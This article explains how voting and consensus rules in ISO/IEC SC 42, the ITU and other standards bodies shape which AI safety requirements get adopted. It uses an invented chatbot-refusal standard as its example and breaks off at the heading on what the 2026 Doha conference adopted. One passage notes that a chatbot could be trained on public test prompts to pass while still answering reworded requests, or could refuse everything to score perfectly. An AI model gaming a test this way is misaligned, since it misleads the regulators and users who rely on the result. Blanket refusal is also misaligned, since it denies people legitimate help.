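# How voting rules in technical standards bodies shape which AI safety requirements get adopted

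## What is an AI standard, and when does it set a safety requirement?

A technical standard is a published document that records an agreed way of making, describing or checking something, so that people who have never met can rely on the same thing. Standards cover paper sizes, the layout of bank cards and the methods laboratories use to test the strength of steel. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the best-known ones. Part 2 of their joint Directives, which sets the rules for drafting standards, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that supplies rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021).

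Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover software that produces predictions, text or decisions. Some define terms, some set out how a company should manage risk, and others deal with testing. The organisations that draft and approve them, known as standards bodies, follow published procedures, which differ greatly in who may vote.

### How a voluntary document gains force

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a document does not "in itself impose any obligation upon anyone", and drafters may not include legal or contractual terms. A standard gains force when someone with power over a company refers to it, which can happen through law, public procurement, private contracts or certification.

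A legislature can order companies to follow a named standard, or it can pass a more general law and make the standard a convenient way to comply. The European Union takes the second approach with the AI Act, its main law on AI. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the company as meeting the legal duties the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. International Standards also have a special status under a World Trade Organization agreement, as ISO/IEC (2026) note in Part 1 of the Directives, their procedural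 rules, so a government has a reason to start from them when it writes its own product rules.

Governments can also impose standards through procurement. A ministry buying a chatbot for its benefits office can make conformity with a named standard a condition of the tender, and any supplier that wants the sale then has to meet it, even if no law mentions the standard. GlobalSpec's *Standard Handbook for Electrical Engineers, Fourteenth Edition* describes how voluntary standards in electrical engineering became mandatory once regulators wrote them into rules, government agencies adopted them or companies put them into their specifications.

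Private buyers can do what the ministry does. They can also ask for a certificate, which an outside auditor issues after checking a company against a standard. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, suits this use, and in late 2022 the ISO/IEC committee on AI agreed to ballot a project on requirements for the auditors. Courts may also give standards some force. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of KAN, a German body for standards and workplace safety, warned that in a dispute judges and contract partners may expect a company to have followed even the non-binding passages of a standard.

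### Who holds the vote

Each country votes in ISO and IEC through its national body, the one organisation that represents it there, such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom or SAC for China. A national committee, called a mirror committee, studies each international draft and decides the country's vote and comments. ISO and IEC expect national bodies to take account of all relevant interests at home but let them decide how. National bodies also publish standards for their own countries, many of which are adopted ISO or IEC texts.

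AI work in ISO and IEC belongs mainly to SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, the two organisations' joint committee for information technology. SC 42 first met in April 2018. It runs JTC 1's programme of AI standards and advises other committees whose products use AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ANSI provides the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab, nominated by the United States, as chair until the end of 2027. Experts draft standards in working groups, where they act in a personal capacity, and then national bodies vote, with one vote per country. P-members of the committee must take part and vote, while O-members observe and may comment, but every national body may vote in the late ballots on an International Standard. These procedures partly changed on 5 October 2026, when a single edition of Part 1 replaced the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, as ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) had announced.

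CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which is drafting most of the harmonised standards for the AI Act. National bodies vote here too, but some countries' votes count for more in the formal vote. Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors but do not draft the standards.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose standards arm, ITU-T, calls its standards Recommendations. According to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*, the ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. The companies contribute much of the technical text, but governments cast the formal votes. ITU has two approval routes, traditional and alternative.

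At IEEE SA, the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, either individuals or organisations such as companies vote, depending on the project. Countries have no vote.

### "Shall", "should" and "may"

In ISO and IEC standards, the verb shows whether a provision is a requirement. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a company has to meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, an option the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" grants permission. Drafters use "must" only for constraints that come from elsewhere, such as a national law or a law of nature, so a "must" in an ISO text is information and places no duty on the user.

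ISO/IEC also allow a "shall" requirement only if someone can verify it objectively, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Drafters may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime if no known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. Under these rules, a standard could not include "The chatbot shall be safe". Read strictly, the rules would also exclude a limit on any dangerous behaviour that nobody yet knows how to measure, even if countries wanted to vote for it.

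The type of document further restricts which verbs it may use. International Standards and Technical Specifications may both contain requirements. ISO and IEC publish a Technical Specification when an International Standard cannot win enough support, when consensus is in doubt, or when the subject is still developing. The label on the cover does not show which reason applied. A Technical Report contains only information, such as a survey or an account of the state of the art. It may not include requirements, recommendations or permissions, so a Technical Report on AI safety imposes no duties. In 2020, SC 42 took up functional safety, the engineering of systems so that their failures do not hurt people, as a Technical Report. In April 2023 it agreed to ballot a further project on the subject with "Requirements" in the title.

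### Four levels of content

A reader who knows that a clause is a requirement still has to work out what it requires. Suppose a committee is writing a standard on chatbot refusals, meaning replies that decline to help with a harmful request. The committee could write the requirements at any of four levels, illustrated below with invented clauses in which "provider" means the company that offers the chatbot.

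| Level | What it fixes | Invented clause | What a conforming chatbot could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terms and interfaces | Vocabulary, data formats or protocols | "A refusal is a reply that declines a request. The system shall log each refusal with a reason code from Annex A." | Never refuse anything |
| 2. Process requirement | A duty to do and document something, with the result left open | "The provider shall assess which requests could lead to serious harm, decide how the system is to answer them, and record the decision." | Refuse badly, with its paperwork in order |
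| 3. Test requirement | A duty to run a specified evaluation by a specified method | "The provider shall put the 1,000 harmful prompts in Annex B to the system and report the share refused." | Refuse 3% of them, so long as the provider reports it |
| 4. Performance limit | A result that the system must reach or must not exceed | "The system shall refuse at least 98% of the prompts in Annex B." | Refuse harmless questions as well |

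All four clauses use "shall", so the number of requirements in a standard is a poor measure of how much safety work it involves. The log format at level 1 is as binding as the limit at level 4, but it does not require any chatbot to refuse a request. The format lets two companies exchange records, which regulators may later find useful.

ISO and IEC's drafting rules favour the upper levels. Drafters are to state requirements in terms of performance whenever possible. In the rulebook's example, they should require a table to withstand a given load rather than to have four wooden legs. ISO and IEC also prefer tests on the finished product to requirements on how a factory makes it. They allow exceptions and caution that specifying performance can lead to long, complicated and costly testing, which is a relevant concern for AI.

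A higher level is not always better, as the refusal standard shows. If Annex B is public, a provider can train its chatbot on those 1,000 prompts and pass, even if the chatbot still answers the same requests when they are reworded. A chatbot that refuses every request scores 100% but is useless, so the committee would also need to limit refusals of harmless questions. A 98% requirement is also less strict than it sounds. If a chatbot complies on 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

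Tests also become outdated. ISO (2026) gives a project 36 months to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to a year for an International Standard, and a first edition may then stand for five years before the committee must review it. Test prompts chosen at the start of a project could be eight years old by then. The committee can revise the standard sooner, but someone has to propose the revision and do the work. A demanding process requirement, checked by auditors who know the subject, may well protect people better than a strict limit on an outdated test. The levels therefore measure how specific a duty is, not how much it improves safety.

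### Consensus is not unanimity

A clause at any level needs consensus, which a joint ISO and IEC guide formally defined in 2004. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, repeats the definition in its entry *consensus* (2013). Under this definition, consensus is "general agreement" in which no important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, reached through a process that tries to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note, it "need not imply unanimity".

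In an ISO or IEC committee, the chair and the other leaders judge whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. To qualify, objectors must have raised it in minuted meetings and maintained it, and they must make up an important part of the interests concerned. ISO/IEC tell the leaders to try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but state that it is "not akin to a right to veto". If the leaders can't resolve it, they can record the objection and carry on, and the objectors can appeal. Sustained opposition plays no role in the formal ballots that follow, where only the vote count matters.

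Hill (2015), in *Paragraph on "Consensus"*, a post to an Internet Governance Forum mailing list, observed that the United Nations has no formal definition of consensus, and that a text proposed by a chair passes "by consensus" if nobody formally objects. On that reading, a single delegation can hold up a text that would pass in an ISO committee, although both institutions would call their method consensus.

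### What might explain the level of a standard

Standards bodies differ in who votes and how much agreement they need, and AI standards differ in how much they require of companies. The question is whether membership, consensus rules and state-backed delegations help explain how far AI standards go beyond shared terms and interfaces to require safety work and evaluation. Answering it requires ballots, comments and adopted texts, because rules of procedure show only what a group of voters could do.

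Several other factors could produce the same pattern. SC 42 has to serve every industry that uses AI and advise other committees, and this broad scope by itself pulls its work towards general vocabulary and process. Technical immaturity could also contribute, since drafters cannot properly write a limit that nobody can verify. Legal demand may matter more than scope or immaturity. The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard. Commercial interest is another possible factor. ISO/IEC tell drafters to take account of market conditions, and acknowledge a tension between what is technically feasible and what the market will pay for. Companies that supply many of the experts also bear the cost of any test they agree to.

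These causes overlap, and all of them could weaken the same text. The case that voting rules shaped a text is strongest where bodies with similar scopes, tools, legal pressures and commercial members still adopt different texts, or where the record shows that negative votes removed a requirement from a draft.

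## How does ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 vote on AI standards?

SC 42 gives each country one vote, but countries use it at only a few points in a standard's development. National bodies vote on whether to start a project and then, often years later, on whether to accept the finished draft. Between those ballots, experts write the text and the committee's officers judge whether there is enough agreement to proceed to the next stage.

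### The committee's members and officers

SC 42 has grown quickly since late 2020, when ISO listed 31 P-members and 16 O-members, with 6 published standards and 22 in development. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) reports 49 P-members and 26 O-members as of September 2025, with 40 published projects and 61 active ones. More than a third of the participating countries were developing countries. ISO now links 59 of the committee's standards to the UN's development goals, so the published total has probably risen since.

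ANSI, as the secretariat, appoints the committee manager. Both the secretariat and the chair must set aside national positions, and the chair has no vote. They still have influence because they judge consensus and propose how to handle comments.

More than 800 experts work on SC 42's projects, mostly in working groups. Five working groups belong to SC 42 alone. In November 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed the convenors who run them as coming from five different countries: Canada for foundational standards, the United States for data, Ireland for trustworthiness, Japan for use cases and China for computing methods. The trustworthiness group handles subjects such as robustness and reliability. SC 42 also has six joint working groups with other committees, including one on functional safety with an IEC subcommittee and one on testing with JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee.

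Organisations that do not represent countries can take part as liaisons. SC 42's liaisons include the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Category A liaisons, the closest kind, may propose new standards and appoint experts to working groups, but they do not vote in ballots.

### One draft, from proposal to publication

The thresholds below come from the 2026 edition of the Directives. Earlier SC 42 ballots followed older rules, including ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024).

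| Stage | Who may speak | Who votes | What passes it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal (NP) | P-members, in their ballot replies | P-members | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from at least five P-members that voted yes | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Working draft (WD) | Experts in the working group | Nobody | Consensus in the group | No fixed period |
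| Committee draft (CD) | P-members, O-members and liaisons | Usually nobody | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry draft (DIS) | All national bodies | All national bodies | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final draft (FDIS) | All national bodies, but their comments wait for the next review | All national bodies | The same double test as the DIS | 6 weeks |
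| Publication | The committee manager and project leader, in a last check | Nobody | Correction of errors | Up to 6 weeks |

If BSI, the British national body, wants SC 42 to write the standard on chatbot refusals described earlier, it fills in a proposal form, nominates a project leader and attaches a first draft, or at least an outline. A P-member that votes against the proposal has to give a reason, or its vote does not count. The secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is good.

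In a committee with 17 or more P-members, a proposed project must win the vote, and at least five of the members that voted yes must also nominate experts. The minimum is four in smaller committees, and any committee may set a higher one. If BSI wins the vote but finds only three countries willing to send experts, it can ask for a further four-week ballot to find the other two. Five of SC 42's 49 P-members are therefore enough to staff a project, although others may join.

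The experts, who act in a personal capacity, then write a working draft by consensus, without a ballot. If the group wants to widen the scope or make significant technical changes to the project, two-thirds of the P-members voting must agree.

At the committee stage, members comment on the draft on behalf of their countries. The secretariat has four weeks to compile the comments and propose a next step, which may be a meeting, a revised draft or a move to the enquiry stage. If two or more P-members disagree with a proposal to revise the draft or move it to enquiry, the committee has to discuss it at a meeting. If consensus on a revised draft remains unclear, a two-thirds vote of P-members may settle it. The chair can also skip this stage and, according to ISO, no longer needs a committee decision to do so under the new rules. ISO/IEC say the chair should not skip it if doing so could compromise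 consensus or quality.

The enquiry draft is the first version that every national body can vote on, including those outside SC 42. A country cannot vote yes on condition that the committee changes the text. If Country A would accept the refusals standard only without its 98% limit, it has to vote no and explain why in technical comments. The working group then goes through all the comments. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication, without an FDIS ballot. If it passes but needs technical changes, the chair can send it to an FDIS ballot or hold another eight-week enquiry ballot. If it fails, the options are another enquiry ballot, a return to the committee stage, a draft Technical Specification or cancellation.

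The text is fixed by the final draft, so countries accept or reject the whole document. The committee keeps any comments for the next review. If the draft fails, the committee can revise it and try again, publish it as a Technical Specification, or cancel it.

These ballots and consultations take 38 weeks if there is one committee draft and each runs for its standard period. Drafting and work on comments take up most of the project's remaining time. ISO or IEC automatically cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry stage by six months before its 36-month limit.

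Time that laboratories spend comparing their results on the same test does not count towards the 36 months, an exception that could matter a great deal for AI safety tests. A committee could therefore put the project on hold while ten laboratories checked whether they got the same score from Annex B.

### How the double test counts votes

Both parts of the test exclude abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments. These exclusions can affect the result.

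Suppose that only the 49 P-members respond to an enquiry ballot, with 20 voting yes, 6 voting no and 23 abstaining. Abstentions do not count, so 77% of the 26 counted votes are in favour and 23% are against. The draft passes with the support of 20 of the 49 countries. If a seventh country votes no, the negative share rises to 26% and the draft fails, even though 74% of the counted votes support it. If that country gives no technical reasons, its vote does not count and the draft passes.

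When only P-members vote, the quarter rule is stricter than the two-thirds rule, since no more than 25% against means at least 75% in favour. The two-thirds rule matters when many other countries vote yes. If all 49 P-members vote and 17 oppose the draft, it fails however many other countries support it.

A P-member can abstain without penalty, but if it misses a formal ballot and does not respond satisfactorily to a reminder within four weeks, it becomes an O-member. ISO/IEC encourage countries to abstain when they lack a national consensus or the expertise to judge. A fairly small group of countries may therefore decide the result on a specialised AI draft.

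The need for technical reasons also affects which objections are useful. If a country's comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager must contact it within two weeks, and any remaining disagreement goes to the technical management board, which oversees technical work in ISO or IEC. A country that thinks the refusals standard requires too little would do better to propose a specific test than to write that the draft neglects safety.

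### What a draft can lose before a ballot

The refusals standard could start with a 98% limit and lose it before its first full ballot, without any country having voted to remove it. This could first happen in the scope, the short statement of what the document covers. If BSI's proposal promises "guidance on refusals", an expert who later asks for a binding limit will probably be told that it falls outside the project.

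ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records two scope changes that the committee approved unanimously in April 2024. ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, "provides guidance" on controlling and monitoring AI systems, while ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating software that processes language, includes requirements on how to apply its metrics. The members and voting rules were the same for both, so the voting rules alone cannot explain the difference. The subjects may explain it better, because measuring the accuracy of a language system is a more established practice than measuring human oversight. However, ISO/IEC 23282 concerns the quality of results, so it is not an example of a safety test.

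The division of work between committees can also keep a test out of the standards. At the same meeting, SC 42 considered a proposal from the software engineering subcommittee for a standard on testing machine learning systems. SC 42 preferred that the project not go ahead, because it overlapped with a document already in development, but wanted the joint working group on testing to take it if it did. That group's plans from 2025 include a standard on testing machine learning systems, so work on the subject continued in another project.

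The proposer of a standard also shapes it by nominating the project leader and usually supplying the first draft, and experts who want something else have to argue for it. If the committee appoints a project editor, that person must follow the group's instructions but still has to turn long discussions into specific wording. No single country holds this role across SC 42, whose April 2024 resolutions name twelve editors for new or proposed projects, from nine countries and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

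A requirement can also weaken when national bodies comment on a draft. Committees have to respond to every comment, but they do not have to accept any. Suppose three countries call the 98% limit unworkable and two want to keep it. Changing "shall" to "should" would let all five stay with the project, but it would make the limit a recommendation. Later ballots cover the whole document, so a country that wants the "shall" back has to persuade the group or vote against the entire draft.

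Comment meetings can disadvantage small delegations, which may not be able to follow every discussion. SC 42 set up a group in October 2022 to look at how it resolves comments. By 2024 it was giving national bodies at least four weeks to respond to any issue that needed their reply and that a comment meeting had not considered.

### Moving to a weaker type of document

If the committee cannot resolve the technical issues in time, it may also publish the text as a Technical Specification while it waits for agreement on an International Standard. The vote needed to publish depends on the type of document.

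| Type | Can it contain requirements? | Vote needed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | The double test, open to all national bodies |
| Technical Specification | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members voting |
| Publicly Available Specification | Yes | More than half of P-members voting |
| Technical Report | No | More than half of P-members voting |

If all 49 P-members vote on the refusals standard and split 33 to 16, with no other country voting, it fails as an International Standard because 33% of the votes are negative. The same split would pass it as a Technical Specification. Its clauses could stay the same, including the 98% limit, but it would lose the title of International Standard and some standing in trade law. Publishing it as a Technical Report instead would remove every requirement.

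Documents can also move in the other direction. SC 42's functional safety work went from a Technical Report to a Technical Specification with requirements. In April 2024 the committee split that specification into three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. The scopes of the first two list the same topics in almost the same words, so whether a given clause is a requirement or guidance depends largely on which part it ends up in. The 2025 business plan mentions turning the series into an International Standard in a second edition. It also forecast publication within 36 months, whereas the target in the 2024 resolution was April 2026.

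### Adopting a text from outside

SC 42 can adopt documents from outside as well as write its own standards. Until October 2026 it could adopt them through a fast-track procedure or through JTC 1's own route for publicly available specifications, which are documents that another organisation has already published. A single adoption process has now replaced both.

The secretariat, any P-member or a Category A liaison can propose an existing document from any source, provided the organisation that published it agrees. An organisation can also apply to become a Recognized Submitter, which lets it submit its own documents. Approval requires the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting in an eight-week ballot, and the status initially lasts two years.

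In either case, the P-members then vote for four weeks on whether to start, again with a two-thirds threshold. The chair decides whether to open the enquiry ballot, where the usual double test applies. If the document passes and needs no immediate technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it needs changes, the adoption ends unless the submission form allowed the normal process as a fallback.

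The formal ballots in this process take 16 weeks, or 24 if an organisation first has to become a Recognized Submitter. The committee skips its own working draft and committee draft, so countries mostly choose between adopting the outside text and adopting nothing. Safety content therefore depends heavily on who wrote that text and under what rules. An industry group could submit a data format with no safety content, but MLCommons, as a Category A liaison, could also propose a test.

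The drafting rules are also looser for adopted documents. These must follow ISO and IEC policies on matters such as patents and copyright, but most of the other drafting rules, including the one that requirements must be verifiable, are only recommendations. SC 42 could therefore in principle adopt an unverifiable requirement that its own experts would not have been allowed to write.

The Publicly Available Specification in the table above is something different, despite the name. It is a type of document for urgent market needs, which a committee can write itself or take from outside. After six years at most, the committee has to turn it into another type of document or let it lapse.

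### Appeals

A P-member can appeal within eight weeks of a decision if it believes that SC 42 has broken the rules or that the decision is against the interests of trade or of public factors such as safety, health or the environment. The appeal goes first to JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, then to the technical management board and finally to the council board, whose decision is final.

An appeal on safety grounds over a new proposal, committee draft, enquiry draft or final draft must also raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Country B would struggle to meet that test if it lost the 98% limit during comment resolution and its only objection is that the new text is too weak. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the approval stage, so the final ballot may take place before the appeal ends.

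### What outsiders can see of the votes

SC 42's published meeting summaries show that the committee approved a justification study for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how an organisation manages its AI, in April 2020 and a project plan that October. The summaries do not record how each country voted on the later drafts. After an enquiry ballot, the secretariat prepares a report with the result, every comment and its own response, and ISO or IEC circulates it to the national bodies. The national bodies also receive the result of the final ballot. Neither step includes making the report or result public, and the committee's working documents on ISO's website require a login.

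Other rules limit informal disclosure. Journalists may not attend meetings, participants may not comment publicly on others' positions, and the secretariat must destroy any recording once the minutes are approved.

National bodies sometimes post committee papers. The Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national body, has a copy of SC 42's April 2024 resolutions on its website. Of the 25 resolutions, numbered 310 to 334, 24 passed without a recorded objection. On the other, the United States objected to holding a second ballot on whether to start work on a Technical Specification with guidance on lightweight AI systems. The resolution does not include a reason for the objection, and the committee went ahead with the ballot. By September 2025, the committee's business plan listed the specification among its existing projects.

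These resolutions are a poor guide to how much countries disagree about the content of standards, because most of them deal with launching ballots, setting dates and appointing editors. Disagreement over a particular requirement would appear in the comments on drafts, which stay inside the committee unless someone with access makes them public.

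## How does the ITU decide, and what did it decide on AI in 2026?

Governments vote directly in the ITU, whereas countries vote in SC 42 through their national standards bodies, which may be private organisations. On politically sensitive subjects, a single government can stop an ITU draft.

Governments also decide, every four years, what the ITU may work on. Because the ITU is a telecommunications agency, any work it does on chatbots or other AI systems needs some connection to networks. In November 2026, governments met in Doha to revise the resolution that sets out this connection. The United States reportedly wanted to bar the ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

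### Conference, assembly and study groups

The Plenipotentiary Conference is the ITU's "highest policy-making body", according to the ITU's *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026). It elects the senior officials, agrees the strategic and financial plans, and passes resolutions that direct the staff. It can also amend the Constitution and the Convention, the ITU's governing treaties.

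The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), which meets every four years, governs ITU's standards arm, ITU-T. The foreword to ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) says that the assembly chooses the topics and the study groups then produce the Recommendations. The assembly also sets the working rules, in its Resolution 1. According to eTrade for all, members agreed on eight new resolutions, including one on AI, at the last assembly, in New Delhi in October 2024.

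Study groups draft the standards, and each group covers a field such as security or future networks. Members submit written contributions, and an editor builds a draft from them over several meetings.

Each member state has one vote regardless of size, but loses it if it falls two years behind on its dues. Companies can join ITU-T as Sector Members, or more cheaply as Associates, who normally work in one study group. Universities join as Academia. None of these members can vote, but all can attend study groups, submit text and supply editors. Chinese firms did this with their proposals on facial recognition and on "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocol.

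Outsiders can do much less at the Plenipotentiary Conference. According to ITU's *Documents*, the conference's guide to submissions, only member states and the State of Palestine may make proposals, and Palestine may not propose treaty amendments. Observers who attend in an advisory capacity may submit only information documents, and must do so through the secretary-general. A company that wants to change the ITU's AI mandate therefore has to persuade a government to propose the change.

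### Two routes to a Recommendation

A draft becomes a Recommendation through either the traditional approval process, set out in Resolution 1, or the faster alternative process, set out in Recommendation A.8. The thresholds below have applied for many years, but the assembly can amend Resolution 1 each time it meets, so anyone relying on a deadline should check the current edition.

| Step | Traditional process | Alternative process |
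|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Texts with policy or regulatory implications, and texts where this is in doubt | Other technical texts |
| First decision | The study group determines that the draft is mature | The study group, or one of its working parties, consents to start the review |
| Written stage | Only member states reply; at least 70% of replies must support considering the draft | Members have four weeks to comment; without substantive comments, the draft passes |
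| After comments | The study group can amend the draft at its next meeting | A revised draft goes to a three-week review or to the next study group meeting |
| Decision at a meeting | Passes if no member state present opposes it | Passes if no more than one member state present opposes it |

Suppose a study group wants to adopt the refusals standard, limited to telephone companies' customer-service chatbots to keep it within the ITU's field. On the traditional route, the ITU's standardization director announces the plan at least three months before the deciding meeting and asks governments whether the study group may consider the draft. If 40 governments reply, at least 28 (70%) must say yes for the draft to proceed.

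Even after a draft passes the 70% threshold, it fails if one government at the meeting opposes it. A government with milder doubts can ask the meeting to record its concern, ask for a few more weeks to decide, or abstain, which does not count as opposition.

On the alternative route, the same draft could become a Recommendation without any votes in its favour, because it passes if no member sends a substantive comment during the four-week "last call". If a dispute reaches a study group meeting, two governments can block the draft by opposing it.

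Defeating an enquiry draft in SC 42 takes 13 negative votes if all 49 P-members vote and no other country does. At the ITU, one or two governments can block a text, but they have to attend and object in front of the others. Any government that dislikes a text can therefore make ITU approval hard, though a text that no government watches closely passes easily.

This affects which kinds of content are more likely to be approved. A log format for refusals looks like an ordinary technical matter, so it would probably take the alternative route. A rule that a chatbot must refuse 98% of certain requests comes closer to regulating what companies may offer the public. A government could argue that the rule has regulatory implications, and even doubt on this point is enough to move the draft to the slower route, where a single objection blocks it. The typical subjects for that route are telephone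 numbering, addressing, tariffs and accounting, and the rules do not specifically list AI safety. A study group could decide that a test method with no pass mark is purely technical.

A record of a contested approval would show whether governments use these powers against safety requirements, but such records are hard for outsiders to find. ITU-T generally restricts study group reports to members, so the public usually sees only the finished Recommendation, not the objections that shaped it or the drafts that failed.

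### What the ITU may do on AI

The ITU has worked on AI since 2017, and its Plenipotentiary Conference adopted its first resolution devoted to this work in Bucharest in 2022. Under *Resolution 214* (2022), the ITU is, "within its mandate and core competencies", to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and to foster networks on which others can deploy AI.

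The instructions to the secretary-general have the same focus. The staff should concentrate on using AI to make networks more efficient and building networks that can support AI. They should also work with other UN agencies on uses of AI for development, advise developing countries, and report on AI every year to the ITU Council, which governs the organisation between conferences.

Resolution 214 contains no instruction to write safety requirements or tests. The words "safety", "risk", "ethics" and "governance" do not appear in it. AI standards appear only in a passage about other organisations, which names UNESCO, the OECD and JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. On a narrow reading, the resolution leaves general AI standards to those bodies.

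The New Delhi assembly went further two years later. Under its Resolution 101, study groups should keep applying AI to telecommunications when they develop Recommendations, guidelines, best practices and "assessment procedures". The listed subjects include reliability, security, energy use and AI-enabled networks. Study groups should also review their AI Recommendations periodically as the technology changes. This resolution is separate from the Plenipotentiary Conference's older Resolution 101, which covers internet protocol networks.

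Assessment procedures could include a test requirement, the third of the four levels. Governments also recognised the need to work together on the trustworthiness of AI in telecommunications. A study group could therefore write a test under Resolution 101 for an AI system that manages a mobile network, and perhaps for a telephone company's chatbot. It would struggle to justify a test for a general chatbot with no particular link to a network. The resolution does not require study groups to write any tests.

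A third resolution covers the ITU's development work. An ITU secretariat report for a Council working group lists it alongside the other two as Resolution 91, adopted in Baku in 2025. The secretariat says Resolution 214 guides its AI programme, "amplified by" two UN General Assembly resolutions, one of which concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The secretariat therefore draws on a broader source than Resolution 214 alone.

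The ITU's reported work on AI is similarly broad. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the secretary-general sent to the Council in March, sorts the AI activities into three pillars, the third called "Standards and Policy". The resolution calls for efficient networks, studies and advice. A government that thought the ITU was moving into AI policy could point to this difference, while one that welcomed the work could reply that the Council received such a report every year.

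### Who wrote the first drafts

The United States helped create this mandate. In September 2022, three weeks before the Bucharest conference opened, it and Canada proposed a new resolution, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). European governments submitted their own text, and the conference combined the two into Resolution 214, which kept the title of the first proposal but spelled out "ICTs".

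Similarly, in New Delhi, the title of Australia, Canada and the United States' *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024) ended with "in support of telecommunications/ICTs", and the adopted title of Resolution 101 ends the same way. A title is limited evidence about the rest of a text, but this one sets the scope by directing study groups towards AI that serves networks.

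Other governments wanted a different emphasis. *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector*, an undated common proposal from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, called for work "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". Its lead contact was from China, with assisting contacts from India, Malaysia and Iran. In the adopted Resolution 101, trustworthiness appears in the introductory clauses, and safety appears only in the title of a UN resolution. It is unclear whether the proposal went to the New Delhi assembly or to a later conference, so the comparison does not show that the assembly rejected it.

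In June 2024, China, Brazil, Cuba, Russia and Pakistan's *Proposal to establish a Council working group on artificial intelligence* (2024) also asked the Council to discuss whether such a group was needed and feasible. Four months later, Resolution 101 invited members to follow the ITU's AI work through an existing Council group on digital development, which has since received the secretariat's AI report. This suggests that AI oversight stayed in a forum where it competes for time with many other subjects.

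### Six proposals for Doha

Preparation for the 2026 conference began in regional groups. The African Telecommunications Union, ATU (2026), made AI one of its 12 priority areas and included the ITU's role in AI governance among the main issues for its members. At the end of April, three ATU working groups were deciding which of about 65 proposals to adopt as common African positions. In July, RCC (2026), a group of communications administrations from former Soviet states, considered proposals on the opportunities and risks of AI at a meeting that a Cuban delegation joined.

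Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who writes about the ITU, described the resulting proposals a week before the conference in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. He counted 287 contributions from member states on all subjects. Six proposed changes to Resolution 214:

- the United States
- the African Telecommunications Union
- CEPT, the group of European telecommunications administrations
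- Australia
- China, India and Viet Nam, together
- the Arab States

In an opinion piece that favours keeping the 2022 resolution, Rutkowski called every proposal except the American one "modest". The five texts he described this way may differ from one another, but his description at least suggests that China, India and Viet Nam did not use this conference to seek a general mandate on AI safety. Three of the six proposals came from regional groups, whose members had negotiated a shared position before they reached Doha.

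According to the article's summary, the US text would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

The effect of changing the term would depend on how the ITU interpreted the new one. If "super intelligence" were just a new name for AI, little would change. If it meant only systems far more capable than people, the resolution would no longer clearly cover everyday work such as using machine learning to manage network traffic.

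The prohibition would probably matter most for safety standards. Resolution 214 does not address governance, which has left the secretariat room to include policy in its AI work, and an express ban would remove that room. Depending on its wording, the ban could also restrict the study groups, because regulators may rely on any test that a standards body publishes. If a telecommunications regulator adopted an ITU test for network AI, for example, it would be using the ITU's work for regulation. That objection would apply much less to a data format.

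Governments had little time to study the American text. The ITU posted the addendum on Resolution 214 on 25 October, 15 days before the conference opened, according to the list of the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). The ITU's firm deadline for contributions was 19 October, but the proposal may have met it, because posting can lag behind submission.

The choice of a resolution was deliberate. In its main submission, the United States (2026) asked for no changes to the Constitution and Convention, and argued that governments can change policy more effectively by revising resolutions. A resolution needs no national ratification and the next conference can revise it, so governments could use the same method that gave the ITU an AI mandate in 2022 to remove much of it.

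### What the conference adopted

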